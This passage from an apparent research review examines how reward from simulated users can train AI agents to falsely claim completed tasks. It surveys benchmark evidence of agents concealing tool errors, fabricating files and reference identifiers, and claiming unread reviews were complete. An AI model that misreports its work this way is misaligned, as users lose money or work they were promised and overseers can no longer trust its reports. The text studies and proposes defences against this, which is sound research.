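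Rad and colleagues didn't apply their model to reports of failure, but it is simple to extend. In the extended model, the better a simulated user's verdicts track the outcomes of an honest agent, the more reward that agent gains by starting to lie. Once the agent always claims success, the simulated user accepts finished and unfinished tasks equally often, so its verdicts no longer carry any information about the outcome.

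The training method may also resist the change. The usual GRPO objective, which *MDP-GRPO* (2026) sets out, includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, with a weight called β. If training maximized the average verdict minus this penalty, a standard result gives the best policy. It multiplies the reference model's odds of lying by

e^((a − h)/β)

Suppose the reference model lies after 1% of failures, and a − h is 0.85. The trained agent would lie after about 2% of failures with β = 1, and about 98% with β = 0.1. The exact figures would differ under GRPO, which rescales the rewards. A heavy penalty can almost cancel the incentive but can't reverse it, and it also limits how much the agent learns of what the developer does want.

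Training can also reinforce only behavior that the agent produces. In the model of Rad and colleagues, behavior that starts with zero probability stays there. An agent that never made a false completion claim would not learn that such claims are rewarded. Advani found that current agents do make them. Careful instructions seem to reduce the problem without removing it. In *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), Zhu, Xie and colleagues tested a policy that ties an agent's claims to its evidence, and found substantially fewer reporting errors after tool failures.

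Training can reinforce lies even when they are rare. If an agent lies after 1% of failures, about 8% of groups of eight attempts at a failed refund will contain at least one lie. A single accepted lie among seven rejected honest reports gets an advantage of about +2.65, more than either lie got when there were two. *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which advantages become more lopsided as fewer attempts in a group are rewarded.

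The change would start slowly, though. In Rad and colleagues' equation, with a = 0.95 and h = 0.10, the rate of lying grows roughly 400 times faster when the agent lies after half of its failures than when it lies after 1%. A short training run that began with a mostly honest agent might therefore show almost no increase in lying, and a developer could easily mistake this for evidence that the reward is safe.

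### Lang and colleagues' theory of partial observation

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study a more general version of the problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of an agent's attempts, a system learns a reward function from their choices, and the agent trains on that function. Earlier theory assumed that the people could see everything that happened. Lang and colleagues assume that they see only observations, and that different events can produce the same observation.

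Their model has four main parts:

- The true return, G, is how good a sequence of events really was for the evaluator.
- The belief, B, is the probability that the evaluator assigns to each possible sequence of hidden states after seeing the observations.
- The observed return, G_obs, is the average of G under that belief, or how good the events look.
- J and J_obs are the averages of G and G_obs over everything that a policy does, where a policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions.

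The evaluator usually prefers the attempt that looks better, and does so more reliably when the difference is large. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons and deterministic observations, RLHF selects a policy that maximizes J_obs, which measures how good the policy's attempts look to the evaluator on average. It does so even if another policy has a higher J, which measures how good the attempts actually are.

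An overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and an underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short of G. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs than a reference policy. It shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower J than the reference policy. An agent that overjustifies gives the evaluator a more accurate picture but achieves worse results.

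In one of their examples, an agent has installed graphics drivers and must now install CUDA, a software package. It can do this normally, so that any failure appears in the log, or with a command that hides error messages. The return is 11 if the installation succeeds, −4 if it visibly fails, and 1 if the agent stops after the drivers. Hiding a failure lowers the return by a further amount, r. When nothing about CUDA appears in the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped early or hid a failure.

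RLHF trains the agent to hide errors whenever the evaluator gives a hidden failure a probability below 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, this threshold is about 83%. An evaluator who was 80% sure that a failure lay behind a silent log would value that log at −3.8, still better than a visible failure at −4. When Lang and colleagues simulated the example, the agent's behavior switched at the predicted threshold.

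Their central result, Theorem 4.5, compares a policy that is truly best with one that looks best. It has these conditions:

- The same state always produces the same observation.
- The truly best policy doesn't have the highest possible J_obs.
- The best-looking policy doesn't have the highest possible J.

Under these conditions, the best-looking policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best one. For any policy, the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error equals J_obs − J. This difference is larger for the best-looking policy because it has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best one. It must therefore have a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error or both.

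The theorem doesn't imply that every evaluator with a limited view will produce a deceptive agent. It doesn't apply when the policy that looks best to the evaluator is also truly best. Even when it does apply, the result may be overjustification alone. In another example, an agent fills the log with details the user doesn't want, because a skeptical evaluator would otherwise doubt that an installation had succeeded.

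Lang and colleagues explicitly exclude cases in which the agent itself tells the evaluator what happened, such as an AI system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures her that they are growing. They do this by assuming that observations depend only on the state of the environment and not directly on the agent's actions. Their analysis therefore doesn't cover messages such as "Your refund is processed."

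The model can still accommodate the agent's messages if the state includes those already sent. The state then consists of the backend and the transcript. Sending a message changes the transcript, and the simulated user observes only the transcript. Observations are deterministic and again depend only on the state. This is an interpretation of the theory, and Lang and colleagues do not analyze this case, but later work takes similar approaches. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) include actions in the record of what happened and let observations depend on that record. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) define a version of their model in which the human's observations include messages from the AI.

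Suppose a refund that arrives is worth 1 to the customer, a failed refund that the agent admits is worth 0.10, and one that it conceals is worth 0. The simulated user gives a completion claim a 95% chance of being true and always believes a failure report. The tool still works 80% of the time.

| Policy | True value, J | Observed value, J_obs | Overestimation error | Underestimation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
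| Reports honestly | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Always claims success | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Always claiming success has a lower true value, a higher observed value and a larger overestimation error than the other policy, which makes it a case of deceptive inflation. The underestimation error is the same for both policies, so there is no overjustification. The observed values match the average rewards in the earlier example because the verdict is the reward here, so the agent doesn't need a reward function learned from comparisons.

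Rating messages differently would not necessarily help. Lang and colleagues give an example with three actions, in which the best action and a worse one produce the same observation. No matter how the evaluator chooses between observations, training selects one of the two inferior actions.

Penalising lies can help if something other than the simulated user detects them. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) have a monitor read the agent's full record and a verifier check the monitor's accusations. They prove that, with a perfect verifier, an honest policy scores higher than a dishonest one if the expected penalty for the dishonest policy exceeds its extra evaluation error. In the refund example, J_obs exceeds J by 0.15 for the agent that always claims success and falls short of it by 0.04 for the honest agent, so the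 extra error is 0.19. The dishonest agent lies in 20% of episodes, so a penalty of more than 0.95 for each lie would satisfy the condition.

### Evaluators who know the agent

Lang and colleagues also identify a case without this problem. J_obs equals J if the evaluator knows the agent's exact policy, understands how the environment works and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. When such an evaluator reads "Your refund is processed" from an agent that always writes it, she learns nothing. She puts the chance of a refund at 80%, the rate at which the tool works, and values the policy at 0.80. When an honest agent writes the same sentence, she knows the money arrived, so she values the honest policy higher, at 0.82.

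Lang and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic, and a fixed simulated user doesn't meet them. Emmons and colleagues work out what a person would need to know to hold calibrated beliefs, meaning beliefs that match how often things are true. If the agent's policy is fixed, it is enough to know that policy and how the environment works. If the agent changes between rounds, its initial policy and the rule by which it changes are enough.

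The agent changes with every training update, and the simulated user's prompt normally describes neither the agent's policy nor the update rule. The probability that the simulated user assigns to a completion claim being true might therefore be right at the start and wrong later. For example, 95% would be correct for an agent that falsely claims completion after about 21% of its failures. If training led the agent to do so after every failure, the correct figure would be 80%, but the simulated user would still assign 95%.

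A developer could measure how often the agent lies and update the simulated user's prompt with the result. But even if the prompt described the agent's policy perfectly, ordinary GRPO training would still give the agent an incentive to lie. Suppose the agent lies after 25% of failures and the prompt includes this rate. The simulated user then estimates a 94% chance that the refund was made when the agent claims completion. On a prompt where the refund has failed, each false claim therefore earns 0.94 and each honest report earns 0.10, so training reinforces the false claims. As false claims become more common, the estimate falls towards 80%, but a false claim still earns far more than an honest report.

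The equality between J_obs and J applies to a policy's average score, so it would help a developer choose between two finished agents, one honest and one not. GRPO instead compares several attempts by the same agent. An evaluator who knows how often that agent lies still can't tell which of its claims are false.

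## How often agents report work they did not do

Training can reinforce false completion claims only if agents already make some. Current agents do, in anywhere from almost none to most of their failures, depending on the model, the task and what a study counts as false.

### Customer-service conversations

The evidence closest to the refund example comes from Advani, who analyzed 9,876 runs from the public τ²-bench leaderboard. The runs cover eight model families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents failed 1,730 times, and in 616 of those failures (36% of failures and about 6% of all runs) the agent claimed success in its closing message. In another 753, the agent admitted it couldn't finish, handed the customer to a human or asked whether to proceed. The other 361 closing messages were ambiguous.

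The share of failures that agents reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The two Claude models were at 30–35%, and the Gemini models and GLM-5 were at 40–50%. Advani found that Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, used that reasoning to explain why the action should have worked, and then told the customer that it had worked.

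Rates like these give training plenty to reinforce. An agent that falsely claims success after 36% of its failures would do so at least once in about 97% of groups of eight failed attempts. At GPT-5.2's 13%, the figure is about 67%. (Real rates vary from task to task, which would lower both figures somewhat.)

Advani uses text patterns to label failed runs. A run counts as a false success if its closing message contains completion language, such as "successfully", "has been" or "you're all set", and no admission or handover, such as "I cannot". Human annotators read 200 of the labelled runs, half false successes and half honest failures, and agreed with the labels 91.5% of the time.

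But the patterns don't cover the tool calls, so they can't distinguish an action the agent never took from a wrong action it reported truthfully. If an agent moves the Denver flight instead of the Boston one and says so, as in the earlier example, the run fails and the agent's message can match a pattern even though it is true. The annotators saw the full runs, so they could have caught such cases. Advani describes the 17 disagreements between annotators and patterns, and none is of this kind. Either truthful reports of wrong actions are rare, or the annotators also counted them as false successes.

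The patterns can also miss false claims. If an agent falsely confirms a refund and then ends with "You're welcome!", the closing message matches neither list. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than 36%.

Advani also ran a version of the analysis that doesn't depend on wording, using AppWorld, which tests agents on everyday tasks in simulated email, payment, shopping and music apps. Agents can record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Among 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, the agent had recorded success in 1,425 (75.8%).

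This figure is weak evidence about current agents, because the four models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3, date from 2024. It also excludes 1,042 runs in which the same kinds of agent stopped without recording a status. If those count as failures, the share drops to about 49%. An agent that missed one requirement might also have recorded success because it believed it had completed the task.

### Broken tools and pressure

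Failures in τ²-bench have many causes, and the agent may not know that it has failed. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed some of this uncertainty by making tasks impossible. They gave 11 models 200 tasks in which, for example, the file-reading tool was broken or the document to download didn't exist. The instructions did not encourage the agent to lie.

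When the file reader was broken, the agents answered without disclosing the problem 62.5% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. When the document didn't exist, agents fabricated a file and passed it off as the real one in 45% of cases. GPT-5 never did this. It often wrote a substitute file but always labelled the contents as synthetic. However, when the download tool was missing, GPT-5 failed to report the problem 72.5% of the time.

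The wording of the request strongly affected concealment rates. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one of several options, which left little room to report a failure. Dropping that requirement cut the concealment rates of three models from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. Telling the same models not to guess and to report anything unusual cut their rates from 64–83% to 25–50%.

AgentDecept, published in October 2026, tests newer models and gives them reasons to mislead. Zhang and colleagues made 477 versions of 257 AppWorld tasks that put pressure on the agent but always leave it able to give an honest answer. In some, a notice from an authority conflicts with the user's request. In others, a tool returns corrupted data, a sponsor favors one product, or a quota cuts off the agent's searches. Some of the pressure is extreme, such as a warning that a result contradicting the user's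 expectation "receives zero acceptance credit and permanently retires this assistant instance".

| Model | Deceptive runs | Runs with a clear verdict | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 472 | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 405 | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 | 466 | 2.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 29 | 465 | 6.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59 | 466 | 12.7% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 66 | 465 | 14.2% |
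| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62 | 414 | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 77 | 468 | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 114 | 459 | 24.8% |

Of the 414 deceptive runs that the judge could assign to a type, 343 were falsifications, or outright false statements. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota during a Gmail cleanup, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread.

Newer models don't always mislead less often. Gemini 3.8 Flash, released in September 2026, misled in 16.5% of runs, compared with 12.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released a year earlier.

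The rates are shares of all runs with a clear verdict, including successful runs, so the nearest comparison is Advani's 6% of all runs, not the 36% of failures. The judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was also one of the models tested. It reached no clear verdict on 72 of GPT-6 Astra's 477 runs, so Astra's low rate is less certain than Claude Opus 5's.

It is unclear how much of this the pressure caused. Each task also has a version without pressure, but Zhang and colleagues use these versions only as reference runs for the judge and report no deception rates for them.

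A smaller experiment delayed the authority notice on 24 tasks where Gemini 3.8 Flash had been deceptive after receiving it at the start. With a delay of two turns, 12 of 23 judged runs were deceptive. With a delay of 15 turns, most runs ended before the notice arrived. Six runs were still deceptive, and in four of them the agent never received the notice. This suggests that some of the deception doesn't depend on the notice, although the model had already misled the user once on each of these tasks.

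### Feasible work left unfinished

Agents can report work they did not do even without a broken tool or a threat. In OverclaimBench, published in September 2026, Smyth and colleagues gave 12 models file reviews they could have completed, with working tools, neutral prompts, and files that fit in each model's context window.

The agents left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Of these incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading. The agent explicitly claimed to have covered everything in 52.8% of the incomplete reviews and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%. Agents made these explicit false claims in 36% of all runs.

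Every model misled in more than half of its incomplete reviews, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Grok 4.6 usually did so by not mentioning the gap, and made an explicit false claim in only 10% of its incomplete reviews. Claude Fable 5 and Qwen3.8-27B made explicit false claims in 74% of theirs.

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the work to helper agents, called subagents, generally led them to open more files. But when a review was still incomplete, the six models tested this way failed to disclose the gap 83–100% of the time.

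Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behavior, and they refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. The rates therefore apply to long, tedious reviews, not to agents' work in general.

Results for the same model can differ sharply between benchmarks. Claude Opus 5 had no deceptive runs in AgentDecept, yet it falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of 100 OverclaimBench runs. One plausible reason is that AgentDecept usually presents a specific obstacle, which is easy to mention, whereas an unread file produces no error message. A failed refund resembles the AgentDecept tasks because the tool returns an error, but an agent asked to cancel forty orders could stop after thirty without any tool reporting a problem, much as it could skip files in a review.

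### What developers measure

AI companies now test for this behavior themselves and publish results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the cards for its Claude 5 models, and acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. They also note that OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors in coding traffic.

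The section on avoiding deceptive interactions with users in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests called "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool". A test called "Blocker Deception" appears in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update from OpenAI, and in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

### Possible causes

None of these studies involved training an agent, so they can't show that simulated users' verdicts caused the false claims. The argument about rewards doesn't depend on this, because training on verdicts that favor false claims can make them more common, whatever their original cause. But a high rate of false claims isn't evidence that a model was trained this way, because several other explanations fit.

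The rates also describe finished models. A company that fine-tuned an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on its own refund conversations would start with a model that makes false claims at rates like these. But a developer training a new model would start from an earlier version, which might make them more or less often.

One possible cause is imitation. Support conversations in a model's training text probably tend to end with a confirmation, so an agent that reaches the end of a refund conversation may write the usual closing line whether or not the refund went through. Guo and colleagues suggest more broadly that training often emphasizes looking helpful and complete over staying close to what the tools returned. Advani's analysis of Qwen3-Max-Thinking offers slight support. When the model falsely claimed success, the most distinctive phrases in its reasoning included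 "successfully" and "inform the customer". None of the studies tests imitation directly.

Agents may also **lose track of what their tools did**. Guo and colleagues note that a tool error often reaches the agent as a brief line of text, with no clear instruction about how to respond. The software around the model can also contribute. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) found that 13 older models reported tool results without having run any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model.

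The main reason was that the software allowed a model to write a tool call and a final answer in the same message, then ended the run without making the call. The answer contained whatever result the model had expected. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with its native tool-calling interface.

Losing track of the work doesn't explain every false report. In some of Guo and colleagues' runs, the agent's log showed "No results found!" or "Extracted value: None", but the agent then gave the user a specific answer. In OverclaimBench, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. An agent could easily overlook one unread file among many, but it seems less likely to lose track of nine-tenths of the job.

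Smyth and colleagues consider two ways training could have produced overclaiming. Graders may have rewarded apparent success because they could not tell finished work from a convincing report, which is the explanation closest to the argument about simulated users. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did the work they reported, so the reward never had to distinguish doing the work from claiming to have done it. Overclaiming would then appear only later, on longer or more tedious tasks, even if no grader had ever believed a false claim.

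There is some direct evidence that graders were at fault. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. Perhaps honesty about impossible tasks doesn't carry over to tasks that are merely long, or the graders were only part of the cause. Smyth and colleagues don't say whether any of those graders was a simulated user.

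## Whether simulated users believe false claims, and whether suspicion helps

The reward calculations assumed that a simulated user accepts 95% of completion claims, a figure invented for illustration. No published study seems to have measured how often simulated users accept false claims when they see only the agent's messages, so the evidence is indirect. To test this directly, researchers could take conversations in which a refund failed but the agent said it had succeeded, ask the simulated user whether it got its money back, and compare its answers with those for refunds that went through.

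### Ratings from simulated customers

The closest measurement comes from *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), an audit by researchers at Amazon. They collected about 3,700 conversations from τ²-bench's retail and airline tasks, with agents ranging from small open models to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. A language model then played a shopper who had just finished each chat and rated it from 1 to 7. The shopper saw only the spoken messages. A separate check, based mainly on the final state of the database, recorded whether the agent had completed the task.

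The shopper's ratings carried almost no information about whether a conversation succeeded. Their AUROC was 0.49, where guessing would score 0.5. One version of Qwen3-32B completed 37% of its tasks and received an average rating of 5.60, while GPT-5.4 completed 77% and received 5.56.

On airline tasks, 325 of the 523 conversations that satisfied the shopper (62.1%) had failed. That share depends partly on how often the agents failed in the first place, so it helps to look at failed and completed tasks separately. The counts that Bodhwani and colleagues give for a sample of 150 conversations make this possible:

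| Rater | Satisfied when the task failed | Satisfied when the task was completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 as the shopper | 50 of 86 (58%) | 34 of 64 (53%) |
| GPT-5.5 as the shopper | 75 of 86 (87%) | 51 of 64 (80%) |
| Panel of three people | 23 of 86 (27%) | 17 of 64 (27%) |

"Satisfied" means a rating of at least 5, or at least 4 for GPT-5.5, which grades about a point lower. Both simulated shoppers were satisfied slightly more often when the task had failed, but the sample is small and the differences could easily be due to chance. In Rad and colleagues' model, J would be about zero, so verdicts like these would not consistently push an agent towards finishing its tasks.

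However, these figures don't measure how often the shopper believed false claims. The prompt told the shopper to rate how the conversation felt, and the researchers hid the customer's task from it. They cut one agent off after six steps, so that it completed none of its tasks, and the shopper still rated it 4.87 on average, compared with 4.62 for the standard version. A simulated user that knew it had asked for three cancellations might judge more accurately, because it could notice when the agent mentioned only two. On the other hand, the failed conversations include some in which the agent honestly reported failure. If those satisfied the shopper less often, it must have been satisfied with the other failures more often than the table shows.

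The simulated users in the conversations did know what they wanted, and their prompt told them to send a stop marker once the goal was satisfied. Of the 1,485 failed conversations, 96.5% ended normally. Some of these probably ended after the agent honestly reported failure or transferred the user to a human, so not all of them are false acceptances. But counting every normal ending as a success would have rewarded nearly all the failures.

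In one retail conversation, the simulated user's goal was to change all pending T-shirt orders to a purple V-neck. The agent wrote, "Both modifications have been completed successfully", but one pending order was unchanged. The simulated user still sent its stop marker and rated the conversation 7 out of 7. If the agent had changed two orders and overlooked a third, its message would have been true.

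In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026), the simulated user has to continue the conversation until the agent has correctly carried out a series of tool calls. The prompt warns that the user can't see those calls and has "no way" to verify whether the agent made them, so the user has to rely on the agent's own summary.

### Judges that could read the tool results

Advani tested language model judges that, unlike a simulated user, could usually read the tool calls and results. The test used 295 τ²-bench runs and five models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each judge gave a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task, with a confidence rating. The AUROC here is the chance that a judge rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one.

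| What the judge received | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The full run | 0.478 | 0.576 |
| The run without the agent's closing message | 0.521 | 0.640 |
| The full run and a checklist of things to verify | 0.494 | 0.576 |
| Only the user's requests and the tool record | 0.479 | 0.605 |
| The full run, to be reviewed turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 |
| The full run and the task specification | 0.528 | 0.632 |

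Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score in every row, but it would still have ranked the pair wrongly more than a third of the time. Advani gave three of the judges the task specification, which listed the actions the agent should have taken, so those judges could have compared the list with the tool calls.

Four of the five judges did better without the closing message, which suggests that the message misled them more than it informed them. Advani found that judges favored runs with confident completion language over runs whose closing message admitted failure. On a scale from 0 to 1, the three judges measured rated the confident runs 0.27 to 0.36 higher for how "completed" they seemed.

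That comparison involves different runs, so something other than wording could have contributed. In a smaller experiment that changed only the wording, GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 honest failures as confident reports of success. For example, an agent's statement that a refund needed manual approval became a claim that the refund had been "processed and approved successfully". GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict on 11 of the 45 runs that had contained explicit failure language (24%). A simulated user would have had no tool record to check the new message against, so it would probably have changed its verdict more often.

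The most relevant result for rewards comes from pairs of failed runs, one ending in a false claim of success and the other in an honest report of failure. The judges thought the honest run was more likely to have failed in 70% to 82% of pairs, depending on the judge and prompt. If these scores were the reward, an agent that had failed would usually earn more by claiming success. However, a simulated user playing a customer might value honesty more than a judge whose prompt asks only about completion.

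The five judge models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better. Bodhwani and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 as an operations supervisor that read the tool calls and the customer's goal. It reached an AUROC of 0.73, and 20.0% of the conversations it approved had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations.

This test was easier in one way than Advani's, which compared real successes only with false claims of success. In Bodhwani and colleagues' set, the agent admitted some of its failures, so a judge could spot those from the agent's own words. The supervisor still approved 30 of the 86 failures in their sample of 150.

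Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that a judge's reliability depends on what evidence it can see, not on how capable it is. The gap between the supervisor's 0.73 and the shopper's 0.49 fits this, but their instructions also differed. The supervisor had to assess policy and whether the agent resolved the task, while the shopper had to report a feeling. A cleaner test would ask both judges whether the task was done.

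### How simulated users react to mistakes

A simulated user might still catch some false claims if it were quick to object when something seemed wrong, but most current ones are not. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The simulated users were more polite and cooperative than the people, and the agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models. Its success rate was 63.6% with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

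In one airline task, the agent pulled up the wrong reservation. The person playing the customer wrote "Wrong reservation" and repeated it. GPT-4o, playing the customer in the same task, apologized, said it wasn't sure which reservation was right, and told the agent to add bags to the one it had found. This mistake was visible in the conversation, and a simulated user that accepts such a mistake seems unlikely to challenge one it can't see.

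Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o used phrases that signal a change of course, such as "on second thought", in 19.1% of its turns, compared with 8.4% for people. They counted these phrases across whole conversations, not only after the agent had made a mistake, so the figures don't show how often GPT-4o went along with the agent's mistakes. The pattern also varies by model, since GPT-5-mini changed course less often than people did in a smaller comparison.

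Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar comparison on 18 retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users wrote polite phrases in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions in 18.8%, compared with 9.8% for people. The extra questions may not expose false claims, because if the customer asks whether the refund went through, the agent supplies the answer.

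Simulated users may also fail to press for information they can see is missing. Seshadri and colleagues found that the agent left out or misstated information the customer had requested in 31.4% of tasks with simulated users, compared with 12.2% to 23.6% with people, depending on the group. The rate may have been lower with people because they asked again when they didn't get an answer, though these figures also include wrong answers.

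How often a simulated user accepts an agent's claims probably depends on which model plays the user. When Seshadri and colleagues kept the agent fixed and switched the simulated user from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, the agent's success rate on retail tasks rose from 67.0% to 75.9%. An acceptance rate measured with one model may therefore not hold for another.

Simulated users also give generous ratings, but apparently not on task completion. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and the human participants fill in the same survey about the same conversations. GPT-5.1 gave higher marks than the participants did for how human the agent seemed, and was more willing to use it again, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale. It was slightly stricter, by 0.15 points, on whether the agent had completed the task. This is a reason for designers to ask "Did you get your refund?" instead of "How satisfied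 are you?". However, the comparison doesn't show whether GPT-5.1 was stricter about false claims or true ones.

Making simulated users more like people wouldn't necessarily help. When τ-bench scored a run as a failure, the human participants still judged it successful 70.6% of the time, even though their chat window showed some of the agent's tool activity. Part of the disagreement comes from τ-bench, which can fail an agent for solving a problem in an unexpected way. But the rest suggests that a simulated user that perfectly imitated a person would accept many unfinished tasks.

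### Doubting every claim

A designer could tell the simulated user to be suspicious. In the earlier model, the refund tool works with probability p, the simulated user accepts completion claims at rate a, and an honest failure report earns h. A suspicious user who can't tell true claims from false ones simply has a lower a. With p = 0.8 and h = 0.10, as before, the average rewards are:

| Simulated user | a | Honest agent | Agent that always claims success | Gain from lying |
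|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| Suspicious | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Rejects almost everything | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The suspicious user halves the gain from lying, but it also nearly halves the honest agent's reward. The quantity a − h is both what an agent gains by lying after a failure and what an honest agent gains when a refund succeeds instead of failing. Doubting every claim equally therefore weakens the incentive to do the work as much as it weakens the incentive to lie. If doubt removes the gain from lying entirely, an honest agent gets no more reward for a completed refund than for a failed one.

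To be useful, suspicion would have to reduce judges' trust in false claims more than in true ones, and the available tests don't suggest that a prompt can achieve this. In one prompt, Advani told judges to be cautious because agents sometimes claim to have finished when they haven't. No judge exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 with this prompt either, even when it could read the tool results.

Bodhwani and colleagues gave some of their simulated users distrustful personalities. One was an anxious customer who asked the agent to justify each action and wanted repeated reassurance about charges. Another was a skeptical negotiator who challenged fees and refusals. Agents completed 38% of tasks with each, but the two users' satisfaction ratings differed by 1.2 points out of 7.

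It is also hard to make a simulated user push back at the right moments. Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to express uncertainty, object and show frustration after errors, but on 50 tasks this made the simulated user less like a person overall. The share of turns expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, about twice the human rate on those tasks, and the share expressing emotion fell from 1.3% to 0.7%.

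Some difficult simulated customers would make the reward worse because they react badly when an agent admits failure. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, built an impatient user because existing simulated users were too easy on agents. A language model checks whether the agent has admitted failing or being unable to do something, and if so, the user may respond with abuse, threats or demands to hurry. Delays can also trigger an outburst. The chance of an outburst grows with each trigger, and after the first outburst the user stays cynical for the rest of the conversation.

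This is a realistic test of how an agent copes with anger. Shim and colleagues score the agent by the state of the database, so the anger doesn't directly lower its score. But if the user's mood set the reward, honest reports of failure would anger the user, while a false "Your refund is processed" often wouldn't. Then h would fall, and the agent would gain more reward by lying.

Designers also have a reason not to let simulated users argue. *MultiVerse* (2026) limits its simulated user to clarifying the request, partly to prevent hallucinations. It cites τ²-bench's finding that the simulated user inherited from τ-bench made errors in 40–47% of conversations, compared with 16% in a new telecom domain that constrained the user more tightly. A suspicious user needs more freedom than these designs allow, and might reject true claims because of its own mistakes.

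### Asking for proof

A suspicious simulated user could ask for evidence, such as a refund reference number. This helps only if the evidence is harder for a dishonest agent to produce than for an honest one. An agent that has used a working refund tool has probably seen real reference numbers and can make up another in the same format, and the simulated user has no list to check it against.

Agents already invent such details without being asked. In the AgentDecept case described earlier, GLM 5.3 FlashX made up return identifiers after its calls had produced only errors. Zhang and colleagues report that the model had also rejected a sponsor's instruction that conflicted with the user's request. A user who took that refusal as a sign of good faith would have had more reason to believe the invented identifiers.

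Asking for a document may not help either. In AgentDecept's return-label task, the agent that faked the label already had a file with the right name and could have sent it to a user who asked for a copy. Its run scored higher on task completion than the honest one, so a convincing substitute can get a good score even when scoring is automatic. In a similar task, the user wanted to send a resignation letter, but the PDF was empty. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote replacement content, attached the altered file and didn't mention the change in its final report.

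Demanding proof could train agents to fabricate it. Suppose the refund tool returns only "success", with no reference number. An honest agent that has issued the refund has no number to give, so a suspicious customer may reject its true claim. An agent that invents a number passes whether or not the refund went through, so training would reinforce inventing numbers.

Proof works better when the simulated user already knows the right answer. A designer could make the refund tool return a code only when the refund succeeds, and put the same code in the simulated user's private instructions. The agent would then need to make the refund to learn the code. This would let the simulated user check what happened in the backend, which it can't do through suspicion alone. The designer would have to change the code for every attempt, since an agent that practiced the same task repeatedly could memorize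 it.

### What the wording gives away

The best evidence that a message-only user could do better comes from Advani's text classifiers, which learn which words and word pairs distinguish false successes from real ones. They reached AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks they hadn't seen in training, using only the agent's closing message. A neural network with 184 million parameters did no better, so most of the signal seems to be in simple phrasing.

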